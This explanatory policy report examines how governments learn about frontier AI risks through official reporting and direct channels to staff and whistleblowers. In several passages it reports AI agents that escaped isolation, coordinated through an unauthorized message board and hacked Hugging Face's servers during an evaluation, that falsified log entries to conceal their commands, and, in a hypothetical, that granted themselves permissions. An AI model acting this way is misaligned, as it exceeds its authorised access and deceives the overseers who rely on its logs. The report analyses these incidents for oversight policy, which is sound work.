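# Direct government channels to AI researchers and whistleblowers

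## What governments know about advanced AI, and who tells them

Governments learn most of what they know about advanced AI systems from the companies that build them. A direct government channel adds a second source. It is any arrangement by which technical staff (the researchers, engineers and evaluators who build and test the models) give officials information that their management has not selected or edited. It can be as informal as a phone call or as formal as a statutory inspection.

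The companies in question are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The exact definition depends on who writes it. A draft bill that US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June 2026 would place its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

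### Who holds the information

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can break into computer networks. An evaluator gives the model practice targets and a fixed budget of computing power, counts how many targets it breaks into, and reads the logs of what it did. She ends up with a score, but she also knows that the model was still making progress when the budget ran out, that one target was faulty, and that in one run the model tried something nobody had asked for. Her manager has to summarize a week of this work on one page. The executive who signs the report to government has many such pages and needs one sentence on whether the model crossed the company's danger threshold.

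Any of those lost details can change how much weight the sentence deserves. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, warned that developers and policymakers risk underestimating a model if they rely on low-budget tests, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The logs matter too. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking looks like a success, and only the full log shows that the agent made a huge mistake along the way. The evaluator has likely read that log, but quite possibly nobody above her has.

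Test results are only part of what officials might want to hear. Safety information, in the sense that matters here, covers five sorts of fact:

- Capability tests, which measure what a model can do that would be dangerous in the wrong hands or outside anyone's control. UK AISI, for instance, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish unaided, and the AI Security Institute has found that length doubling every few months.
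- Incidents. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.
- Use of unreleased models inside the company. A developer may have a new model writing code on its own servers long before the public hears the model's name. The facts of interest are which permissions the model has and what it has done with them.
- Security, above all of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model. An engineer may know, say, that a forgotten account can still download them.
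- Compliance with the company's own safety rules. If a company has promised to test each model for help with biological weapons before release, the staff who run the test know whether it took place, on which version, and whether it finished before the launch.

US agencies have begun to define the second of these categories, incidents, more precisely. On 16 October 2026, three of them published guidance that defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an agent breaks into another firm's network, that firm may notice and complain. But a near-miss harms nobody outside the company, so officials will learn of it only if the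 company or its staff tell them.

### The official routes in December 2026

Official reporting is what a company tells government with its leadership's approval. Its most visible form is the published safety report, which companies issue when they release a model and sometimes in between. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several apparent attempts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Officials see such reports when the public does, and the company largely decides what goes in them, though California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed broader federal testing and reporting requirements on developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation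 While Prioritizing Security*.

Governments also test models themselves. In the United States, this is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name changed after Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the federal government in an order of 29 September 2026, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

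CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the underlying capability and not just the refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part. The office concentrates on what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its listed duties also include a task other than testing, which is to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

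CAISI has had a difficult year. One director lost the job within days of his hiring in April. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or the industry will now distort CAISI's findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money.

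The Associated Press also found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, though the office did co-write the October guidance on incidents. It has stopped publishing assessments of models. In late November, the newest one on its website covered GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June.

Britain set up its institute in 2023. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. That access is also voluntary. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the arrangement in August 2026 but did not rule out a law. UK AISI publishes broad findings, including an overview based on two years of testing, which its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) summarises. The government discloses much less about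 particular companies. A parliamentary question in January 2026 noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to its Gemini 3 model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test.

The newest route is the voluntary US review, which Trump created with Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower than many summaries of it. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities only. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may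 then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which can happen well before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a single day would fit the wording, and it rules out treating the review as a licence or permit. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

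*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that officials had settled the details of the tests by 3 August, days after the disclosures of breaches by Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials did not publish those details. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review or say whether the company took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman, the chief executive, said so. By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that most open-source developers had not seen even a preview.

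There is a defence of the secrecy. A columnist at Semafor argued that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, that the private sector knows far more about the subject than the state, and that the real use of the review is to give Washington a head start on what is coming. A government would want to keep knowledge of new offensive cyber capabilities private anyway. That seems a good reason to classify the findings, but a much weaker reason to hide the procedure or the names of the participants.

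Little of this had changed by December. The review was still voluntary on 17 November, when Representative Josh Gottheimer was promoting a bill, introduced a week earlier, that would make an NSA review compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Reporting since September gives no sign that the White House has released the framework. Six companies did sign a voluntary one-page accord at the White House on 29 September, promising internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).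 The companies choose and pay the auditors, and as of November the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord.

All of these routes give officials a document or a model. A good tester can learn a great deal about what a model does, but testing it won't reveal what an earlier version did on the company's own servers, or who decided it wasn't worth writing up. Officials need records or people to learn those things.

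### Three kinds of direct channel

The simplest direct channel is a voluntary conversation between an official and a member of a company's technical staff, which either can end. Testing agreements like CAISI's create occasions for these conversations. The channel is direct only if the company does not control what its employee says. If the company picks the speaker and clears the slides, the meeting is official reporting, however frank the speaker sounds. Conversation suits concerns that are too vague for a formal complaint, such as a hunch that a test is measuring the wrong thing.

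In an interview or inspection by right, a statute or contract empowers officials to question staff and examine records, and the company may not refuse or choose who attends. A similar arrangement is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company with continuing access to its staff and systems. The voluntary US review gives officials no power to require interviews or inspections. Gottheimer's bill, as MeriTalk describes it, would require developers to give the NSA their models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, but this duty to report is different from a right to interview the engineer who ran the tests.

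In whistleblowing, a current or former staff member takes the initiative to disclose wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, often against the employer's wishes. This can bring officials facts they would never have thought to ask about, but it exposes the individual to more risk than any other channel. Because of that risk, whistleblowing has its own legal terms. A protected disclosure is one that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Retaliation is such punishment, including dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or a lawsuit. The receiving body is the public office that receives the disclosure.

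Leaking to the press is different from reporting to the government, though people use "whistleblower" for nearly anyone who speaks up. The Associated Press story about CAISI relied on a leak from former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions. The story informed the public and may well have informed Congress. But a reporter cannot order anyone to hand over logs, and officials who learn of a problem through the press get only what the reporter chose to print.

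In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic employee, agreed in public without resigning. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development, according to CBS News. Such warnings may influence policy. Trump made a series of policy changes after Coxon resigned, though the order of events does not prove that the resignation caused them. As reported, the warnings described what researchers believe and want but included no fact about a particular model that an agency could check.

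Internal dissent is disagreement raised within the company, as when an evaluator objects to her manager, writes to the safety team, or refuses to sign off on a result. This may be the quickest way to fix the problem, and if it works, no official needs to hear of it. If it fails, she may take her logs to a government agency, which is whistleblowing. The law may protect her in one case and not the other, even though the facts are the same.

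## Why company reports to government can be incomplete

A company's report can mislead officials even if every sentence in it is true. Some companies do lie, but most gaps in official reporting come from ordinary decisions about what to include, how to word it and when to send the report, and from facts that never reach the people who make those decisions.

### Where information goes missing

A company selects the facts that go into its reports. If a dangerous model passes a safety test half the time by luck, a company that runs the test three times has a seven-in-eight chance of seeing at least one pass, which it can truthfully report. Officials will catch this only if they ask how many times the company ran the test. Legal duties to publish don't guarantee complete reports either. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, notes that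 a company can comply with California's frontier safety law by publishing documents that meet the formal requirements but contain nothing meaningful. His example is xAI, whose safety framework describes the company's precautions in cursory, general terms.

A company may also leave out an event because it decides the government doesn't need to know about it. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology. According to CryptoSlate's summary of a New York Times story, executives told staff but not the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but the FBI is better placed than a company's executives to judge whether a hacker works for a foreign government.

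A company can take time to notice a problem, and then more time to tell anyone about it. Only the second delay is a decision about disclosure. Companies have decent reasons to wait, since first accounts of an incident are often wrong. But if a company waits until it is sure, its report may be accurate but arrive too late for officials to influence the situation.

A company can frame an incident through its wording and emphasis. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) headed its first announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". OpenAI admitted later in the announcement that its models were responsible. But busy officials sometimes read only the heading, and from this one they would not guess that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face.

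Summarizing also removes information. An evaluator's week of work can become one sentence in an executive's report, with more lost at each level of management. If each of three managers has a 70% chance of keeping a particular caveat, it reaches the top only about a third of the time, even if nobody tries to hide it. Caveats are also the most likely details to be cut, because they are long and tentative while summaries are supposed to be short and definite.

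How a company divides its safety work affects who can see the overall risk. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. This team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, but The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) found that the new arrangement was not in dispute: senior staff in different teams now handle separate risks, such as biological and cyber risk. The Next Web concluded that no single team now has the full picture. OpenAI responds that all these leaders report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If so, she has the full picture, though she presumably has to assemble it from other people's summaries.

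A good argument for the change is that a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit beside the engineers may understand each danger better. Officials might then get better answers about cyber risk or biological risk alone, but a worse answer about how dangerous a model is overall. OpenAI seems to see the value of central responsibility in at least one area, since its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) included a plan to centralize its response to incidents.

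Staff also censor themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He also claimed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. Kokotajlo is one former employee with strong views, and he was describing the company as it was more than two years ago. But the incentive he describes is general. Bullock and Arnold (2025) observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that employees often see wrongdoing well before the government does and keep quiet for fear of retaliation, and dismissals of researchers have not eased that fear.

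People can censor themselves without feeling afraid. Kokotajlo also warned of groupthink, in which people come to find reasonable whatever most of their colleagues believe and whatever their incentives favor. An engineer in that position gives no warning because she has decided that there is nothing to warn about.

Finally, executives may not know what happened. In the Hugging Face case even the records were partly unreliable, because OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to alter or hide the traces of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators from the research organization METR evaluated contained faked entries, which showed an agent running a different command from the one it ran. The investigators called this small-scale, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). An executive who trusts such a log will pass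 on its errors in good faith. A direct channel helps if an engineer has noticed a problem that the executive missed, but not if nobody in the company has noticed it.

### A model of advice that nobody can check

A company reporting to officials may know more than they do, want something slightly different, and be unable to prove what it says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models advisers in this position. Under its assumptions, an adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in, never the exact truth.

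Suppose the danger of a new model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows this number, but the government must choose how strictly to respond, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Officials want the response to equal the danger. The company wants it to be 0.05 below the danger, perhaps because restrictions would reduce its sales. Each side knows what the other wants, and the company faces no penalty for a false statement.

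If officials believe any figure a company reports, the company has a reason not to report the exact danger. Suppose the danger is 0.60, but the company can get the response it wants by reporting 0.55. Officials come to expect this and add 0.05 to every figure, so the company subtracts another 0.05, and this continues until the figures carry no information.

Reports that use rough categories can still be credible, because a company that wants to understate the danger has to report a whole category lower, which may make the government's response weaker than even the company would like. Officials base their response on the midpoint of the reported category, which is their best guess of the danger. For the categories to be credible, a company whose danger lies exactly on the border between two categories must have no preference about which one it reports. Otherwise, companies near the border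 would all report the same category.

The widths follow from that condition. If the danger at the border is b, the lower range has width w and the upper range has width v, then the lower message produces a response of b − w/2 and the upper one b + v/2. These are equally far from the response the company wants, b − 0.05, only if w/2 − 0.05 = v/2 + 0.05, so v = w − 0.2. Each range must be 0.2 narrower than the one below it, which is four times the gap between what the two sides want.

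With three ranges, the widths are w, w − 0.2 and w − 0.4. They must add up to 1, so w is 0.533.

| Message | Danger it covers | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| "Medium" | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
| "High" | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

The company whose model has a danger of 0.60 will now tell the truth. It wants a response of 0.55. "Medium" brings 0.70, which is stricter than it wants, but "low" brings 0.267, which is much further off. A fourth message is impossible because the last range would need a width of −0.05. The general formulas in *Cheap Talk*, a set of game theory lecture slides (Dean, 2017), give the same borders and the same maximum of three messages.

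A report of low risk is therefore the least informative message. "High" places the danger within a band 0.133 wide, while "low" covers more than half of the possibilities, from a harmless model to a fairly dangerous one. An official who hears that a model is low-risk learns something, but much less than the word suggests.

If the gap grows to 0.25, each range would have to be 1.0 narrower than the one below it. That leaves no room for a second range, so the company sends the same message whatever it knows, and officials learn nothing from it.

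With a small gap, the government loses much less information. At 0.05, the three messages remove about 81% of its initial uncertainty, measured as variance. Averaged over all levels of danger, the government's response is also further from what the company wants than it would be if the company could commit to reporting exact figures. So the company has a selfish reason to accept outside checks, at least before it knows what they will find.

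The three messages are also the best case. As Dean points out, the same assumptions always allow an outcome in which officials ignore everything they hear. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands. The assumptions are weaker than the mathematics. Real companies deal with officials repeatedly and risk lawsuits and their reputations if they mislead them, which should make them more informative than the model predicts. There is also no obvious way to measure the gap between an actual company's interests and the government's. That gap probably widens just before a product launch or a stock-market listing, when officials most want an honest answer.

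### What a second adviser adds

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extended the theory to a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn, as an official might by hearing from the company and then phoning one of its engineers. In the model, consulting both is always worthwhile if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

Strict regulation would cost an engineer with a large holding of company shares money, so she leans the same way as her employer, though perhaps less far. If the gap between her preferences and the officials' were 0.02, she could credibly distinguish five levels of danger, while the company could distinguish three. Officials would do better to listen to her than to the company, whose account would add nothing to hers. If she leans further than the company does, they gain nothing by consulting her as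 well.

Suppose an engineer fears a catastrophe and wants officials to be stricter than they think is right. She leans the opposite way from her employer, so her second opinion always helps, because she has no reason to go along with the company's understatements and the company has good reason to challenge her exaggerations.

One round of this still won't bring out the whole truth, but Krishna and Morgan found that an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal may. That gives officials a reason to put an insider's claim to the company and then take the company's answer back to the insider. But doing so could easily expose her. If only four people could have made the claim, for example, the company will know whom to suspect.

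In the model, everyone knows each adviser's bias, but a real official often won't. An engineer may both hold shares in her company and fear a catastrophe, and she may not know herself which matters more to her. The model supports only a modest practical lesson, that officials may learn little more from ten reassuring engineers with stock options than from one, while a single worried colleague can change what they know.

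### Evidence that officials can check

All of this applies to claims made without proof. Theoretical results are much more encouraging when people can provide evidence, such as an engineer's log. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) surveys situations in which sellers choose what to reveal but can prove what they say. The classic result is that sellers don't benefit from withholding information.

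Suppose a company has tested a model and the log shows a danger score of 10, 20, 30 or 40, each equally likely. The company can hand over the log or withhold it, but can't forge it. If it withholds the log, officials might begin by assuming the average score, 25. A company with a 10 or 20 would rather officials knew its real score, so it hands over the log. Officials would then infer that a company withholding its log has a 30 or 40, an average of 35, so a company with a 30 hands over its log too. Only a company with a 40 would still withhold its log, so officials could infer its score, through a process economists call unraveling.

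It works only if officials know that the log exists. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the company never ran the test. Officials can no longer treat silence as an admission, since an untested model has an expected score of 25. Companies with a 10 or a 20 still report their scores, but companies with a 30 or a 40 now do better by saying nothing, because officials who hear nothing will estimate the danger at about 28, only slightly worse than average, even for the most dangerous model. Some information always stays hidden in such situations. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example, in which a seller with bad results stays silent and is mistaken for one with inconclusive results.

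Selective reporting can backfire on a company. It might publicly promise to run one test, then privately run several more and reveal only the results it likes. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that if officials are unsure enough about how many extra tests the company could run, and the company stands to gain from picking among the results, it does worse than if it had bound itself to the promised test alone. Officials discount the results they see because the company might be withholding others.

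An insider's most useful contribution may be a small piece of information. For example, an engineer could tell an official that the company ran a second evaluation in March without revealing its results or any technical secrets. The official could then request that specific evaluation and, if the company refused to share it, consider what the refusal suggests.

### What government learned in 2026, and when

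The Hugging Face breach began as a test of how well several OpenAI models could hack. OpenAI meant the AI agents to work separately and without internet access. More than 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, MeriTalk reports, citing METR's assessment. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

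Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reported that Hugging Face dated the hacking to 9–13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI said it had worked out only the day before that its agents were probably responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Hugging Face itself was told roughly ten days after the intrusion.

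So law enforcement first heard about the attack from the victim. The most important date here, when OpenAI first told a federal agency, seems to be missing from the public record.

The companies released details of the attack slowly. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, and a day later neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune (2026). By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement.

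That report traced the behavior behind the breach to OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation on 9 September, claimed there was evidence that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. He also complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI told the senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

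Hawley's charge goes further than the assessment he cites. METR looked mainly at the week of 7–13 July and did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the unauthorized behavior. Someone may have seen odd messages in May or June and taken them for a harmless glitch, or understood them but failed to convince a manager, or a warning may have reached an executive who decided to carry on. These possibilities would leave much the same public record, but officials could learn a good deal about which one happened by talking to the people who saw the first signs.

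The delays in detection and reporting are easier to separate in the case of Australia's Medicare portal, a government website for the country's public health insurance. The unauthorized access took place in June 2026, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September. Detection therefore took at least a month and possibly three. The government then went another 10 to 40 days without knowing, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. With earlier notice, a portal's operators could use those days to check their logs and close the hole. A reporting deadline would have shortened the reporting delay but not the time to detection.

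The US government's surprise in June 2026 is weaker evidence. On 12 June, the Trump administration used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock writes that a vulnerability prompted the decision, that people disagree about how serious it was, and that the government was "apparently caught by surprise" and had to improvise. He does not claim that Anthropic withheld anything. Officials may have learned of the vulnerability as soon as Anthropic did, or had the information but lacked the staff to make sense of it. The episode mainly shows that the government had no settled way to respond.

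Both OpenAI cases involved delays, and in the Medicare case part of the delay came after the company knew about the problem. But neither chronology shows why anyone waited. Lawyers may have wanted to check the facts, engineers may have been busy fixing the problem, or someone may have hoped to avoid bad publicity. Officials lose the same amount of time whatever the reason, but to find out which it was, they would need to see internal messages or talk to the people who wrote them.

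### When companies volunteer bad news

Companies do publish findings that hurt them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of its own research infrastructure. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spend six days examining what the agents had done, and METR took no payment. Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

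Unraveling might explain some of this candor. Hugging Face had already disclosed an attack, so OpenAI had little reason to expect people to take its silence as good news, and its rivals knew that people would start asking about their models too. A company gives better evidence of good faith when it voluntarily reports an event that nobody outside suspected. OpenAI did this when it reported that its models had also got into accounts on four other services, and Anthropic did it in its September report on scientists who had apparently tried to use Claude for dangerous biological research.

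Filtering can also be useful. Managers catch mistakes before they reach the government, and a report that explained exactly how the agents broke in might help the next attacker. Not all companies resist stricter rules, either. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for mandatory national requirements, and that the company's proposals included rules on reporting incidents.

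Such rules would narrow the gaps but probably not close them. US securities markets have had strict disclosure laws for generations, yet the Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to whistleblowers since 2012, as Bullock and Arnold point out.

Some executives have sounded more alarmed than the officials who oversee them. Elon Musk has often warned that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns, according to Bullock. Crawford and Sobel's model can account for companies that don't play down danger. If a company gains from alarm, perhaps because it attracts attention or because strict rules would hurt its rivals more, the ranges reverse, so "high" becomes the vague message and "low" the precise one. An official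 who doesn't know whether a company gains from alarm or from reassurance can't tell which of its statements to discount.

A forceful warning can also contain very little information. Musk founded xAI, the company with the cursory safety framework. Officials who listened to his speeches would know he was worried, but not what xAI's tests had found.

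## Voluntary conversations between officials and technical staff

The easiest way for officials to learn what technical staff know is to ask them. This requires no new law, and either side can start the conversation, although the employee may breach her contract by taking part.

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years on its technical staff. Seven months later, he asked a Senate subcommittee for "a clear point of contact" and legal protection, which would make people like him willing to talk (Saunders 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). Under questioning, he added that insiders can't tell which parts of government have expertise in which problems, and that they want to reach someone who understands the issue and can act on it (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

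A conversation is a trusted channel if it meets five conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold:

- The official knows that the speaker is genuine. A caller who claims to work at OpenAI might be a journalist or a competitor.
- The speaker knows who will learn of the conversation. A well-meaning official can promise discretion and then copy six colleagues into an email.
- Management chooses neither the speaker nor the content.
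- The official can understand the answer.
- Something follows from it. An official with no power, or no time, can understand a warning perfectly and do nothing.

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a company lets an unreleased model write code on its servers. Twice in October, the model gave itself permissions without approval. The team responsible fixed the problem and told no one outside the company. One of its engineers thinks a government tester should know.

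The engineer makes first contact from her own phone, because the company can read messages on its own systems. She leaves the incident out of her first message and asks which official deals with AI agents inside companies, and who else would read what she sends. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who testified alongside Saunders, wanted an agency that staff could call with hypothetical questions like this. If the engineer dislikes the answers, she can stop there without having disclosed the incident.

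The official has to check her identity without calling her employer. A staff badge on a video call is some evidence, but video is now easy to fake. It is better if someone at the agency has worked with her before, or can ask about something only her team would know. Even then, he has confirmed only where she works, and she may still be wrong about the model.

Before an official and a technical employee discuss an incident, they agree on what the official will write down, whether the notes will include the employee's name, and who can read them. An honest official will promise less than the employee would like, because the official can't control what a court or Congress might demand. The official can at least keep the name in a separate file, so that colleagues who need the facts don't see it.

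Then he asks which version of the model it was, what permissions it had before and after, whether she read the logs herself or heard about them from a colleague, and what would show that she is mistaken.

Her company could fairly object that she doesn't speak for it, and she may not know that another team had approved the permissions. This is a good reason not to treat her account as the company's position, but the official doesn't need to, because he wants to know what she saw. The objection is much stronger if she starts to explain her executives' motives, because she is probably guessing.

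The follow-up is the hardest step. If the official asks the company about two permission changes in October, it will know that somebody talked and will suspect everyone who saw the logs. So he asks a broader question. For example, he could ask every developer with a testing agreement to list its control incidents and near-misses from the past six months, using the definitions that US agencies published in October 2026. Any of hundreds of employees could have prompted that question, or none of them. If he asks it every quarter, it doesn't suggest that anyone talked, because the company would have received it anyway.

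If the company lists both events, he can discuss them without mentioning the engineer. If it leaves them out, that could mean that the company is hiding them, that it doesn't count them as near-misses, or that the engineer misread the log. A narrower question might settle the matter but would expose her more, so he should ask her before he sends it. The company can also decline to answer, which is the main argument for giving officials the power to compel interviews.

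### Testers, secondments and closed briefings

Few arrangements meet all five conditions. These ratings are rough:

| Form | Speaker is genuine | Speaker knows the audience | Management stays out | Official understands | Something follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing contact with government testers | Yes | Mostly | Depends on who picks the staff | Yes | Sometimes |
| Secondment | Yes | Mostly | Depends on the contract | Yes | Sometimes |
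| Closed briefing for legislators | Yes | Partly | Depends on who arranges it | Often not | Sometimes |
| Public testimony | Yes | Yes, everyone | Yes, for former staff | Often not | Sometimes |
| Joint statement by staff | Yes, if someone checks the signatures | Yes, everyone | Doubtful if executives sign | Yes | Rarely |

Government testers at CAISI and UK AISI work with company researchers to set up tests, so they know whom they are talking to and can follow a technical answer. An engineer's remark that a test needs a bigger computing budget may help them more than a formal briefing. But the company can decide who joins a call, and testers who press too hard may lose access to the next model.

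OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share models with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the senators that the success of such a deal would depend on details like timing and access. She expected outsiders to struggle to judge it because much of the testing would happen in private, and suggested that Congress ask the testers whether they had the terms, money and staff they needed. Congress could also ask whether the testers can speak to engineers without a manager present.

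In a secondment, someone works for another organization for a while and then returns. Mitchell suggested that officials bound by confidentiality agreements could work inside a company and see how its systems work. An official working there hears things that nobody would put in a report, but the agreement determines what she may tell her agency. If the company has to approve what she reports, the agency is getting the company's official account again. An engineer on loan to the government brings skills that agencies lack, but her employer probably chose her, and she will soon be working for it again.

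Secondments and long-standing contacts also carry a risk of capture, in which officials come to favor the companies they deal with. Mitchell pointed out that big technology companies offer million-dollar pay packages. David Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's responsible AI team, said one way to recruit for government is to find people who have already made good money in industry, can earn less for a few years and know they will go back. An official who hopes to join OpenAI next year may ask it easier questions without noticing. Once he works there, he may also reveal the name of an engineer who spoke to him while he was in government.

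Agencies could make officials wait a year before joining a company they have dealt with, but this would put off some of the few people qualified for the job. A less burdensome precaution is to have two officials in every important conversation, though then one more person knows who the engineer is.

Closed briefings for legislators vary widely. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2024 hearing, recalled that Sam Altman had assured him in his office that there would be safeguards. Although the conversation was private, it was official reporting because Altman was the chief executive. Mitchell gave a better example of why closed briefings are useful when she declined to describe in public some techniques for finding illegal images in training data, because malicious people might be watching, and offered to follow up privately. However, a legislator's office is a poor place to keep a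 source secret, since several aides may need to know what was said.

### Officials who can follow the answer

At the same hearing, Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses that the American people did not understand what they were talking about, and that he often didn't either. Senator Dick Durbin doubted that the government could regulate the industry without a team that nearly matched the industry's own. Low pay is only part of the difficulty in recruiting such a team. Toner knew several people who wanted to work for the government but found its hiring processes impossible, and she said that recruits who got in had to use extremely old devices.

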